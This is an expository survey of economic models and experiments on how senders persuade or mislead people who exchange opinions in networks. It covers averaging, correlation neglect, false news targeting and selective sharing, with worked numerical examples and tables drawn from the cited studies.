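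These results depend on treating an uninformed receiver's prior as an opinion like any other. Corrao also considers a variant by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, in which people who have heard nothing hold no opinion until a neighbour has one. A message to a single receiver then spreads without being averaged with the priors of uninformed people, so the company succeeds with probability 2/3 through Ann, Bob or any one of the nine customers.

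### Correct about the sender, naive about friends

Corrao's receivers use Bayes' rule to interpret the sender's message, which requires them to know the experiment, but then average their friends' opinions without asking where these came from. Under the company's experiment for isolated customers, an opinion of 0 proves that the software is bad. A customer who used Bayes' rule throughout would refuse the software on hearing that a friend held that opinion, whereas one who averages only lowers her own opinion.

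Corrao defends the combination as a rule of thumb for people who know neither the whole network nor the experiments that the sender chose for others. The inconsistency disappears if the numbers are interpreted as actions instead of beliefs, and people move towards the average because they want to act like their neighbours.

The inconsistency does no harm when the sender reaches everyone with a public message, because all receivers then hold the same correct opinion and averaging doesn't change it. It matters when the sender reaches only Ann. Bob's prior contains no information that she lacks, so if they both used Bayes' rule, he would adopt her opinion and she would ignore his. The sender would then succeed with probability 2/3, and the pair would act correctly two times in three. Because they average instead, the sender has to offer stronger evidence, and they act correctly 79 percent of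 the time.

Corrao adds that a public message is also enough if receivers share their opinions truthfully and update by Bayes' rule until they agree, because the sender could announce at the start the information that leads to the final agreement. The crucial assumption is therefore that people agree before the sender collects its payoff. In Kerman and colleagues' circle network, customers hear from their neighbours only once before they act. The company gains from private messages there because five customers adopt while four refuse.

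### False news among people who average

A receiver who uses Bayes' rule and knows the sender's experiment does at least as well, on average, as she would by ignoring it. *When Is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?* (Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2022) studies people without this protection. A *principal*, such as a firm or a government, wants them to take one action whatever the truth, for instance to refuse a safe vaccine. People receive a stream of news that would lead everybody to the truth if the principal did not interfere. The principal can pay a fixed cost per person to add false items to the news of chosen people, who cannot tell them from the rest and take everything at face value. Some people already know the truth and never change their minds.

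Each uninformed person keeps averaging what her own news implies with her neighbours' opinions. In the long run, a targeted person's own news points entirely to the false state, and an untargeted person's news points entirely to the true one. A person's belief in the false state therefore settles at

weight on own news × (1 if targeted, 0 if not) + weighted sum of her neighbours' beliefs in the false state.

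Informed people assign probability 0 to the false state. Everyone else acts wrongly if they assign it a probability above a cut-off that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

On the complete network, suppose that everybody gives equal weight to each neighbour and to her own news, and that the principal targets every uninformed person. The uninformed people's belief in the false state then settles at 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of informed people. With four informed people, whoever they are, this belief settles at 0.2 whether the group has 20 members or 20,000.

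People can also be arranged in a ring, where each person listens to one other and gives half the weight to her own news. If the principal targets everybody who is uninformed, an uninformed person who listens to an informed one settles at a belief of 1/2. The next person along settles at 3/4, the next at 7/8, and so on. Mostagir and colleagues prove that on this ring the number of informed people needed to protect everybody grows in proportion to the size of the group, and that they have to be spread evenly around the ring.

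To generalise the contrast, they call a network *dense* if strong enough chains of attention connect everybody. A fixed number of informed people then protects the network, whatever its size and wherever those people are in it. Short chains alone are not enough. Suppose half the people are informed and talk almost only to each other, the uninformed half do the same, and a single link joins the two groups. Anyone can reach anyone else within three steps, but so little attention passes through that link that the principal can still mislead the uninformed group.

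Society's vulnerability to false news also depends on how much weight people give to their own news. If they give it very little, the view of even one informed person eventually spreads to everyone. If they give it nearly all the weight, the principal has to pay to reach each person separately. Society is most vulnerable in between, where people take in false news themselves and also pass on its effects. Greater scepticism about the news therefore does not always help, because it shifts weight from a person's own news to her friends' opinions, which can move a society into the vulnerable range.

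A small example shows how a principal can mislead people through their friends. Ann, Bob, Carla and Dan stand in a line, and Dan knows the truth. Everybody else gives equal weight to each neighbour and to their own news. If the principal sends false news to Ann and Carla, the beliefs in the false state are 0.69 for Ann, 0.38 for Bob and 0.46 for Carla. With a cut-off of 0.35, all three act wrongly, although Bob's own news was accurate. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 makes people easier to mislead, but it can reduce the number misled. If the cost of reaching a person is 1.2 times what the principal gains from one wrong action, the principal now does better by targeting only Ann. Ann and Bob then act wrongly, but Carla does not.

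In Bayesian persuasion, a committed sender announces the experiment, and receivers allow for its slant. Here, the principal's messages always favour the state it wants people to believe in, whatever the truth is, and people who average do not suspect interference. An earlier version by Mostagir and colleagues includes people who use Bayes' rule and know that the principal may be strategic, but not whether it is. The principal never misleads them in the long run, so they have the same role as the informed people.

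### When everybody is a sender

In the models so far, receivers tell each other their real opinions. Munif, Couthures and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics*, let people misstate them. Everyone in the network both sends and receives messages, and each person wants the neighbours who listen to her to end up with opinions close to her own. Opinions range from −1 to 1 and are initially independent. Each person knows her opinion before she chooses her one public message and cannot commit beforehand to a rule for choosing it, so this is cheap talk rather than Bayesian persuasion.

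People exaggerate because their listeners give their opinions only partial weight. Suppose each of Ann's listeners puts half the weight on their own opinion and splits the rest equally between Ann and one other person. Ann's message then has a weight of 1/4, so she would like her listeners to think her opinion is four times as strong as it is. Munif and colleagues call this multiple the *exaggeration factor*. It is higher for people whose listeners give them less weight.

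If Ann's opinion is 0.2, she says 0.8, and if it is 0.25 or more, she says 1, the highest value she can express. The outcome depends on how listeners decode these messages. Naive listeners take them at face value.

Bayesian listeners know that speakers have an incentive to exaggerate, so they cannot take precise messages at face value. If they believed whatever number Ann gave, she would say 0.8 when her opinion was 0.2. In equilibrium, her message can reveal only a range. With an exaggeration factor of 4, three possible messages and all opinions equally likely at the start, she says "neutral" if her opinion is within 1/15 of zero, and otherwise "for" or "against". Listeners take "for" to mean 8/15, the middle of the range from 1/15 to 1. If her opinion is exactly 1/15, Ann would like them to believe 4/15, which is halfway between 0 and 8/15, so she is indifferent between "neutral" and "for".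 More possible messages add distinctions only near zero, and everybody whose opinion is above about 0.07 still sends the same message.

Detail is lost because the senders cannot commit. The model's formula for a sender's loss implies that a person who could commit to a rule before knowing her own opinion would choose to reveal it exactly. Commitment allows the software company, by contrast, to mislead its customers half the time when the software is bad.

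Munif and colleagues simulate repeated exchanges in a well-known friendship network of the 34 members of a university karate club, which split into two factions. They give each member a random initial opinion and vary only how members communicate. With honest messages, the members reach a moderate consensus. With exaggerated messages and naive listeners, they all end up at an extreme. With Bayesian listeners, they stay in separate clusters, none of them at an extreme. Bayesian listening therefore prevents extremism in this simulation but also prevents agreement, because the coarse messages contain too little information to bring the clusters together.

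The comparison rests on one set of starting opinions. The listeners are also fully Bayesian only in the first round. After that, people keep using the same messages and interpretations even though opinions are no longer independent. Munif and colleagues assume this because finding the correct interpretation in every round would require tracking how all the opinions depend on one another.

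## Receivers who count the same report more than once

If everybody has read the same report, people who average their opinions keep the opinion they started with, however often they repeat it to each other. People can also mistake repetition for new evidence. Suppose a customer reads an encouraging report on the software, and two friends then tell her that they also think well of the software. If the friends read the same report, their opinions add nothing to what she knows, and treating them as new evidence makes her surer than she should be.

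Economists use the term *correlation neglect* for treating several messages that rest on one common source as if they were independent. In the definition given by *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022), the receiver knows how reliable each message is on its own but updates as if the messages were independent given the state. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) observed the mistake in the laboratory, and *Correlation Neglect on Social Media* (Huang, Jiang and Lu, 2025) found signs of it in a field experiment on the Chinese platform Weibo.

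### Three rules for two friends

Ann and Bob both start with a prior of 1/3 that the software is good. Both read the same encouraging report, which has a slant of 1/2, and each updates to 1/2. Then they tell each other their beliefs.

The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of the good state divided by that of the bad state. Ann's prior odds are 1/2. The report is twice as likely to be encouraging in the good state as in the bad one, so it doubles her odds to 1, which is a probability of 1/2. What she does with Bob's belief depends on her learning rule:

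- With Bayes' rule, she knows that Bob's belief comes from the report she has already read, so she stays at 1/2.
- With averaging, she takes the mean of 1/2 and 1/2 and also stays at 1/2.
- With correlation neglect, she treats Bob's belief as a second report and doubles her odds again. They rise to 2, which is a probability of 2/3.

The table adds two cases in which the friends have different information.

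| What the friends have read | Their beliefs | Bayes' rule | Averaging | Correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same report | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Two independent reports | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Ann a report, Bob nothing | 1/2 and 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/2 |

Correlation neglect gives the right answer whenever the friends have separate sources. Averaging gives the right answer when they share one, and otherwise makes them too cautious. Averaging also never takes anyone beyond the most extreme opinion in the group, whereas correlation neglect can leave everybody more confident than any single person was before they talked. (The two rules can coincide in other tasks. When the people in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment had to estimate a number from several messages, neglect took the form of averaging the messages.)

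The difference grows if the friends keep talking. Suppose Ann and Bob, now both at 2/3, compare beliefs again and make the same mistake. They move to 8/9, and after one more round to more than 0.99, all because of one report. Levy and Razin (2018), in *Information diffusion in networks with the Bayesian Peer Influence heuristic*, study a rule of this kind, which agrees with Bayes' rule when information is independent. They find that beliefs in a network can become polarised, in contrast to results for rules that average beliefs.

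### One public report, heard m times

A simplified calculation shows how sharing can do worse than isolation. The company sends the same report to all its customers, who know the report's slant and have no other information. Each customer hears it m times, counting her own copy, and treats every copy as new information.

The prior is again 1/3, and a customer adopts if her posterior is at least 1/2. The report is always encouraging when the software is good. If the slant is β, each encouraging copy multiplies her odds by 1/β, so after m copies they are 1/2 × (1/β)^m. She adopts if this is at least 1, which means that β^m is at most 1/2. The largest slant that works is therefore

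β = (1/2)^(1/m).

Levy and colleagues derive the same formula for a single receiver who gets m identical messages, with the prior odds in place of 1/2. A discouraging report still proves that the software is bad, however often she hears it.

| Copies heard | Largest slant | Company succeeds | Group right | Group right if customers use Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
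| 2 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

A customer who hears ten copies of an encouraging report assigns probability 1/2 to the software being good, but the true probability, given the slant, is 0.35. As the number of copies rises, the slant approaches 1, and the group is right only when the software is good.

The harm comes entirely from the company's response. If it kept the slant at 1/2, ten copies of an encouraging report would make a customer 99.8 percent sure that the software is good. She would be far too confident, but she would have adopted after one copy anyway, so the group would still be right two times in three.

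The complete network is the best network for revealing the truth when nine customers use Bayes' rule, but it is worse than isolation when they count copies. Each customer then hears nine copies, so the company can use a slant of 0.93 and succeed with probability 0.95. When the customers are isolated, the company's best private experiment succeeds with probability 14/15, or 0.93. The group is right with probability 0.38 on the complete network and 0.40 in isolation. Seven copies are enough to push this probability below 0.40.

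Customers may also hear different numbers of copies. If the report is public and the critical mass is five, the slant then depends on the fifth-best-connected customer, because the company doesn't need the four who hear fewer copies than she does.

### Voters who also have evidence of their own

Real networks carry more than copies of one report. In the model of Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg (2021), in *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect*, friends pass on real evidence together with the repeats. A newspaper wants voters to re-elect the government. The good state is that the government is competent, and voters want to support it only in that state. Denter and colleagues set out the following sequence in the 2019 working paper:

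1. The newspaper commits to an editorial policy, which fixes the probability of an encouraging report in each state.
2. It learns the state and sends every voter the same report.
3. Each voter also gets a private hint, independent of everybody else's.
4. Each voter truthfully tells her friends how likely the good state looks to her, given the report and her hint.
5. Each voter combines what she has heard and votes.

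The newspaper succeeds if at least half the voters support the government. There are too many voters for any single vote to affect the result, and each voter cares only about voting the right way herself. Everybody gets the same report, so the network matters only through how many friends people have, not how the links are arranged.

A voter with four friends hears five messages, each containing an independent hint and the same report. If she neglects the correlation between the messages, she counts the report five times.

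Denter and colleagues prove that the newspaper always sends the encouraging report when the government is competent. It chooses the slant, which is the probability of sending that report when the government is incompetent, so that exactly half the voters still support the government after an encouraging report. A discouraging report proves that the government is incompetent, and nobody votes for it. A competent government therefore always wins, and an incompetent one wins with a probability equal to the slant.

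The slant is easy to calculate if everybody hears the same number of messages, m, and votes for the government when her posterior is at least 1/2. Consider the middle voter when the government is incompetent, the one with as many voters more favourable to the government as less. Her m hints multiply her odds of the good state by f^m, where f is a number below 1 that is smaller when hints are more accurate. (A hint is a number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean μ in the good state or −μ in the bad one, and f is e^(−2μ²).) Each copy of the encouraging report multiplies her odds by 1/slant. She is just willing to support the government if

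prior odds × (f/slant)^m = 1, which gives slant = f × (prior odds)^(1/m).

A voter who uses Bayes' rule counts the report once and all m hints, so for her

prior odds × f^m/slant = 1, which gives slant = prior odds × f^m.

If a formula gives 1 or more, the newspaper does not need to persuade anyone. Without hints, f is 1, and with a prior of 1/3 the formula for correlation neglect reduces to (1/2)^(1/m), as in the simplified calculation.

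The table uses f = 0.6, so a hint points to the true state about 69 percent of the time. Voters lean against the government when the prior is 1/3 and in its favour when it is 0.6.

| Messages heard | Slant, neglect, prior 1/3 | Slant, neglect, prior 0.6 | Slant, Bayes' rule, prior 1/3 | Slant, Bayes' rule, prior 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
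| 5 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the voters' leaning decides the direction

If voters use Bayes' rule, they count only the new information they get from friends. This makes the median voter harder to mislead, so the newspaper has to report more honestly to keep her support. With unlimited links between voters, its report becomes completely truthful and the electorate always chooses correctly, consistent with Condorcet's jury theorem.

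If voters neglect the correlation, each additional friend gives them one hint and one more copy of the report. When the government is incompetent, the hint on balance lowers the middle voter's odds and the copy raises them. The newspaper controls the net effect through the slant.

Voters who lean against the government start below the threshold, so the messages the middle voter hears must together push her up to it. If she hears two, each must supply half of the push and the report must be quite credible, but if she hears ten, each must supply only a tenth, so a less credible report is enough and the slant rises.

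Voters who lean in favour start above the threshold, so the newspaper can let the pairs push the middle voter down, as long as she does not fall below it. With two messages, each can use up half of her initial margin above the threshold, so the newspaper can slant its report until it barely offsets the hint. With ten messages, each can use up only a tenth, so the newspaper has to slant the report less.

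As the number of messages grows, the amount by which each one must raise a voter's belief, or may lower it, shrinks to zero. In the limit, a copy of the report must exactly offset a hint, whatever the prior was, and the slant approaches f. More accurate hints lower f and make the newspaper more honest, but f never reaches 0, so some bias remains however many links there are. If voters start exactly at the threshold, the slant is f for any number of friends.

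Denter and colleagues prove that the direction is the same when people have different numbers of friends. Any change that tends to give voters more friends raises the slant if they lean against the government and lowers it if they lean in favour. (The discussion in the 2019 working paper swaps the two cases in places, but its propositions and proofs agree with the account here.)

The electorate is right when the government is competent, and when the government is incompetent and the newspaper admits this. With a prior of 1/3, the electorate's accuracy falls from 0.80 when nobody has friends to 0.63 when everybody hears ten messages. With a prior of 0.6, it rises from 0.64 to 0.75. So more sharing can make the electorate right more often even if voters neglect correlation. But voters who use Bayes' rule would be right more than 99 percent of the time in both cases if they heard ten messages.

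The newspaper makes the election outcome much less accurate here. If it published nothing, voters with a single friend each would rely on two hints. In a very large electorate, the outcome would then always be correct under either prior, because the middle voter would support a competent government and oppose an incompetent one. With the newspaper's report, such an electorate is right 72 percent of the time if the prior is 1/3 and 71 percent of the time if it is 0.6. Even an electorate of voters who use Bayes' rule does worse with the report, at 88 and 78 percent respectively, although the report cannot make any of these voters individually less accurate.

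If the newspaper needs a different share of the votes, the limit on the slant is still f, but the slant may not move steadily towards it as the number of friends grows. For example, if the newspaper needs two thirds of the votes and the prior is 0.6, the slant is 0.58 when nobody has friends, falls to 0.54 when everyone has four, and then rises towards 0.60. If the newspaper is unsure of the state, it has to slant less. A newspaper that judges the government correctly nine times in ten can cover up an unfavourable finding at most 52 percent of the time in the limit, instead of 60 percent.

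Denter and colleagues also apply the result to protests. A government outlet that wants to keep attendance below some level is in the same position as the newspaper. Perhaps surprisingly, more links then make it harder to mobilise against an unpopular government and easier to mobilise against a popular one.

### Voters who notice some of the repetition

People may count ten copies as more than one report but fewer than ten. Denter and colleagues let a voter who hears m copies count them as k(m) reports. In the formula, the report's effect then has the exponent k(m) instead of m, so

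slant = (prior odds × f^m)^(1/k(m)).

As the number of links grows without limit, the slant approaches f^(1/L), where L is the share of copies that voters count. For f = 0.6, it approaches 0.36 if they count about half of the copies and 0.006 if they count one in ten. If that share shrinks to zero as links are added, perhaps because people stop being impressed after a few repeats, the slant also goes to zero and the electorate's choice becomes almost certainly correct.

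The slant and the electorate's accuracy need not move in one direction as voters gain friends. Suppose voters with a prior of 1/3 count every copy up to three and ignore the rest. The slant rises from 0.30 with one message (no friends) to 0.48 with three, because each friend adds a copy that counts. It then falls to 0.34 with five messages and 0.14 with ten, because further friends add only hints. The electorate's accuracy falls from 0.80 with one message to 0.68 with three, then rises to 0.90 with ten.

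### A sender who chooses all the messages

In Denter and colleagues' model, the newspaper chooses only the slant. Levy and colleagues consider a sender who faces a single receiver, with no network, and chooses the number of messages, how reliable each is, and how they depend on each other. Their main theorem is that with enough messages, the sender can make the receiver hold any belief the sender chooses in each state, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

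A company that wants sales in both states can succeed by sending identical copies, as in the simplified calculation. A sender with a harder aim needs a different design. Suppose the two states are equally likely and a malicious sender wants the receiver to believe the opposite of the truth. The sender succeeds if the receiver gives the true state a probability of at most 1/3.

With one message, the sender can succeed one time in three by sending one that is right two times in three. With two identical copies, each message can be a little less reliable, and the sender succeeds 41 percent of the time. No number of identical copies can raise the success rate above one half, because a message that changes beliefs at all must point to the true state more often than to the false one.

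The sender does better with messages that sometimes disagree. Suppose the sender uses three messages, each right with probability 2/3. In the good state, all three are encouraging half the time, and otherwise one is encouraging and two are discouraging. In the second case, the encouraging message cancels one of the discouraging ones, so the receiver is left with one discouraging message and her belief in the good state falls to 1/3. The sender does the reverse in the bad state. This misleads her half the time, even though each message is exactly as reliable as she thinks. In the good state, for example, each is encouraging with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

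A receiver who understood the design would never be wrong, because exactly one of the three messages is discouraging in the bad state and exactly two are in the good state. She errs because she counts the messages as votes instead of considering which state produces that combination.

With ten messages, each right 60 percent of the time, the sender succeeds two times in three. In the good state, it sends ten encouraging messages one time in three, and otherwise four encouraging and six discouraging ones. As the number of messages grows, each message can become almost uninformative. The receiver expects the share of encouraging messages to be very close to one value in the good state and another in the bad state, so a tiny shift in that share looks to her like overwhelming evidence. The sender can produce that shift almost every time while keeping each message as reliable as she believes.

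Levy and colleagues describe this as a worst case in which the sender can commit to the whole design and use as many messages as it wants, and the receiver does not suspect any correlation.

Other departures from Bayes' rule give the sender less power. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) study receivers who distort each update, for instance by moving only part of the way from their old belief to the correct new one. A sender can gain by giving such a receiver several reports in sequence, but usually cannot get everything it wants, however many it sends.

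If the company's software is bad, each report on average lowers such a customer's belief that it is good, or leaves it unchanged. In that case her belief averages at most 1/3 and reaches 1/2 with probability at most 2/3. The company therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 7/9, or about 0.78. Correlation neglect removes this limit, because the customer misjudges how likely the messages are as a group. If she treats ten copies of a report with a slant of 0.93 as independent, her belief averages 0.47 even when the software is bad.

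### When the network sets the number of copies

In a network, the sender does not control how many copies of a report each receiver counts. A company with one public report and nine customers can make the report count at most nine times, so it succeeds 95 percent of the time instead of almost always. The limit is tighter for the newspaper in Denter and colleagues' model, because the links that repeat its report also carry hints. As the number of links grows without limit, the share of incompetent governments that the newspaper can save approaches f instead of 1.

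The newspaper could get around this limit by adding copies of its report. If it posts the report through ten accounts that look independent, and every voter reads all ten posts before she talks to her friends, each friend's opinion reflects one hint and ten copies of the report. With unlimited links, the slant then approaches the tenth root of f, which is 0.95, instead of 0.60. Levy and colleagues mention Facebook's attempts to remove what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour as one motive for their work. In this calculation, removing the extra accounts makes the newspaper more honest, even though the voters still neglect correlation.

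A sender who can give receivers separate messages regains some control over the pattern. Each of the nine customers on the circle sees her own message and her two neighbours'. When the software is bad, the company's best experiment for customers who use Bayes' rule discourages two adjacent customers nine times in ten and all nine the tenth time. If the customers neglect correlation, the company can discourage two adjacent customers every time.

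Each message is then encouraging with probability 7/9 in the bad state. A customer who sees three encouraging messages and treats them as independent thinks the probability of seeing them if the software were bad is (7/9)³, or about 0.47. That is below 1/2, so she adopts. The true probability is 5/9. Five customers adopt every time, so the company always succeeds and the group is right one time in three. When the customers on the circle use Bayes' rule, the group is right two times in five.

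Competition between senders does not remove the problem. *Polarized extremes and the confused centre* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2021) studies rival political campaigns aimed at voters who neglect correlation. Campaigners can manipulate these voters even though the voters judge each campaign's reliability correctly. A campaigner does best by coordinating messages so that they seldom carry good news at the same time, and sometimes by bunching all the bad news together.

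### Neglect without a sender

Correlation neglect can improve a group's decision when nobody exploits it. *Correlation Neglect, Voting Behaviour and Information Aggregation* (Levy and Razin, 2015) models voters choosing between a left-wing and a right-wing policy. They lean different ways, but would all agree on the better policy if they knew the state. Each voter gets two signals, which are sometimes copies of each other.

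Suppose a signal is correct 70 percent of the time. Some voters lean right strongly enough to ignore one signal for the left but not two. If such a voter gets the same signal twice and notices, she votes for the right whatever the signal says. If she doesn't notice, she treats it as two signals and follows it, so she votes for the better policy 70 percent of the time. The same holds for voters who lean left to the same degree. If the two kinds of voter are equally common, failing to notice the copies raises the share who vote for the better policy from half to 70 percent on average.

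Each of these voters votes less well by her own standards because she gives too little weight to her preferences, but the electorate as a whole uses its information better. With these signals, neglect raises the better policy's share of the vote in both states when left-leaners make up between 30 and 70 percent of this middle group. If their share is below 30 percent, neglect still helps when the left-wing policy is better, which is when a right-leaning electorate is most likely to choose the wrong policy. The reliability of the signals is fixed in this model, so nobody can respond to the voters' mistake by making the news less honest.

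## How people combine what others tell them

Sharing a public report makes the software customers easier to mislead if they count every copy as new evidence, but not if they use Bayes' rule or average their opinions. Experiments can show which of these rules best describes people's behavior, but most study either how people learn from each other or how they respond to a sender, not both.

### Counting the same source twice

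Enke and Zimmermann asked participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent, unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining that estimate with one of the others. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could work out the original estimates from the averages.

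In one task the true number was 10 and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their mean, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88 because the first computer's 12 counts several times. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

Enke and Zimmermann score each person from 0, for someone who removes the repetition completely, to 1, for someone who treats the messages as independent. In their baseline experiment, the median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw averages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw separate estimates. The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on each task, but the median score was still 0.65.

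The averages combine two types of people, since most participants removed either nearly all the repetition or almost none. For a sender who needs a critical mass, the number of people of each type matters more than the average. Suppose the nine customers share everything, and some count every copy while the rest use Bayes' rule. If at least five count every copy, the company can use a slant of 0.93 and succeed 95 percent of the time without persuading the others. If only four do, the company must also persuade a customer who uses Bayes' rule, and its success rate falls back to 2/3.

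The mistake also depends on how much people have to process. When Enke and Zimmermann used only two computers and one average, the median score fell to 0. It rose to 0.25 when they sent three messages based on the same two computers, although the arithmetic was no harder. In both versions, one of the messages was the right answer. The average score fell by 0.25 when participants switched between tasks with and without repetition, which drew their attention to the difference. So a customer may well notice that a single friend has read the same report they have, but may not notice the repetition when they hear from eight friends.

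These results support the assumption that many people neglect correlation, and they fit the version of Denter and colleagues' model in which voters count only some of the copies. They are less informative about how much harm neglect does under persuasion, because the computers' estimates were unbiased. Double counting therefore made people's answers swing too far in both directions but left them correct on average. A sender who chooses the slant can push all the errors in one direction.

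### Villagers and students

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) studied how people learn from each other in a network. They ran the same experiment with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka in 2011 and with 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City, in 2017. Participants, in groups of seven, guessed which of two bags the experimenters had picked. One bag held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other held two yellow and five blue. Each person saw one ball from the chosen bag, and this hint was right with probability 5/7. Everybody then guessed, saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again, for six rounds on average. Participants had a map of the whole network.

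The experiment compares Bayes' rule with a coarse form of averaging, in which people adopt the majority guess among their neighbours. Under this rule, a group can get stuck on a wrong guess. Suppose three friends are linked to each other and each is also linked to one outsider. If all three start with the wrong guess, each sees two friends who agree with her and at most one outsider who does not, so none of them ever changes her mind. Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a group a *clan* if each member has more links inside it than outside. Groups that average exact probabilities do not get stuck in this way.

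| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stays on a wrong guess that people using Bayes' rule would have changed | 95% | 30% |
| A person does not copy a neighbour who sees everything she sees and more | 83% | 55% |
| A person reacts to a neighbour whose information she already has | 93% | 61% |

The last row is the clearest evidence against Bayes' rule. A person who information-dominates her neighbour learns nothing from the neighbour's guess, whatever she thinks of the neighbour's reasoning. Failing to copy a better-informed neighbour is harder to interpret, because it makes sense if she doubts that the neighbour uses his information well. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) also corrects the condition under which copying is best. The neighbour must be better informed than both the person and all of her other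 neighbours, because copying means acting on information that is one round old. The correction affects only one position in the experiment's networks and leaves the estimates unchanged.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that 10 percent of the villagers and 50 percent of the students used Bayes' rule. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points, and the gap between the groups is less than twice its standard error. Still, both samples suggest a mix of people who use Bayes' rule and people who don't, which the models of persuasion in the previous sections mostly leave out.

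Receivers in the theory of Kerman and colleagues have less to work out than the villagers in this experiment did, because they see their neighbours' actual messages rather than guesses that could be wrong. A customer on the circle who sees a friend's discouraging message doesn't have to think about how the friend reasons. The villagers' behaviour is therefore better evidence on models in which people exchange opinions, such as Corrao's, though even there the match is loose because the villagers could report only one of two guesses. The experiment also cannot show how a sender would try to persuade such people, because nobody designed the villagers' hints.

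### When more links made people less accurate

Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested whether people learn better when they see more of what others have done. They recruited 1,040 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and placed them in groups of 40. Group members took turns guessing which of two equally likely states was true. Each had a private hint that was right 69 percent of the time if used correctly, and saw each earlier guess with probability 1/4 in sparse networks and 3/4 in dense ones. There were 130 groups for each type of network.

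Dasaratha and He announced in advance that they would analyze the last eight people in each group. In sparse networks, these people were right 77.9 percent of the time, 8.7 percentage points more than if they had used a private hint alone. In dense networks, they were right 73.3 percent of the time, a gain of 4.1 points.

If everyone had used Bayes' rule and known that everyone else did, people in the same positions of the dense networks would have been right at least 96.8 percent of the time, so their accuracy could not have been much higher in the sparse networks. If people had treated every earlier guess as resting only on the guesser's own hint, they would have been right about 88 percent of the time in sparse networks and 78 percent in dense ones. The participants were less accurate than either prediction, partly because they relied more on their own hints. They were still more accurate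 in sparse networks than in dense ones, by roughly half the difference that the second assumption predicts.

Neglect makes dense networks worse because the first few guesses influence many later ones, and a person who sees many later guesses counts the early ones again each time. This effect appeared when the last eight people to guess went against their own hints. They did so about equally often in both kinds of network, but were then right 82 percent of the time in sparse networks and 71 percent in dense ones. Averaged over all 40 positions, density made no significant difference, because people who guessed early did slightly better in the dense networks.

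A second experiment with 624 people removed the repetition. The first 32 people in each group saw only their own hints, and the others saw some of these 32 independent guesses. Accuracy now rose with more links, from 68.2 percent for people who saw each guess with probability 1/4 to 72.5 percent for those who saw it with probability 3/4. The lower figure is slightly below what people could achieve using only their private hints. Dasaratha and He suggest that some of the first 32 had not understood the instructions, since they used their own hints correctly only 82 percent of the time.

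The main result resembles Kerman and colleagues' finding that a denser network can bring out the truth less often, but the cause is different. In their model, the sender adapts its messages to the new links, whereas in the experiment the hints were the same in both kinds of network and people misread each other. If denser groups outside the laboratory were more often wrong, an observer would need to know whether the news had changed along with the links to tell the two causes apart.

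### Sharing biased news before a vote

Nearly all models of persuasion in networks assume that people pass on what they receive. Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *News We Like to Share*, let participants decide whether to do so. Their voters form two equal groups, each of which prefers its own candidate but also wants to elect the candidate who suits the true state. Given the payoffs, a voter should abandon her own candidate only if she is at least 79 percent sure that the other one suits the state. Each voter may receive a news item, which she can show to all her neighbours or keep to herself but cannot change.

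In some versions of Pogorelskiy and Shum's study, the news comes from an outlet biased towards the voter's own candidate. Under moderate bias, a voter who gets news sees a favourable item 90 percent of the time if her candidate is right and 60 percent of the time if not. An unfavourable item is then four times as likely when her candidate is wrong, which makes her 80 percent sure of the other candidate, just enough to change her vote. Without bias, an unfavourable item would make her only 70 percent sure. Voters who understood the bias could therefore learn more from an unfavourable item in a moderately biased outlet than in an unbiased one. Under extreme bias, each item is equally likely whichever candidate is right, so the news carries no information.

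Participants shared favourable news more often than unfavourable news, even when everybody was certain to receive an item and others could therefore infer what a silent voter was hiding. They also took the news roughly at face value, without allowing for the source's bias, and most reacted even to items that carried no information.

As a result, the effect of the network depended on whether the news was biased. With unbiased news, groups chose better when they could share, and did best when everyone was linked to everyone else. With biased news, this complete network lost its advantage, while a network that linked voters only to supporters of the same candidate did about as well as before. Pogorelskiy and Shum conclude that bad information threatens collective decisions more than "filter bubbles", in which people hear only from others like themselves.

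Selective sharing would help the software company. Suppose customers pass on encouraging messages, keep discouraging ones to themselves and read nothing into a friend's silence. An encouraged customer then never hears bad news, so on every network the company can use the experiment it would use for isolated customers. It would succeed with probability at least 14/15 even on the complete network, where full sharing limits that probability to 2/3. If customers did draw conclusions from silence, they would work out the hidden messages and the company would gain nothing from selective sharing. Pogorelskiy and Shum's participants seem closer to the first case.

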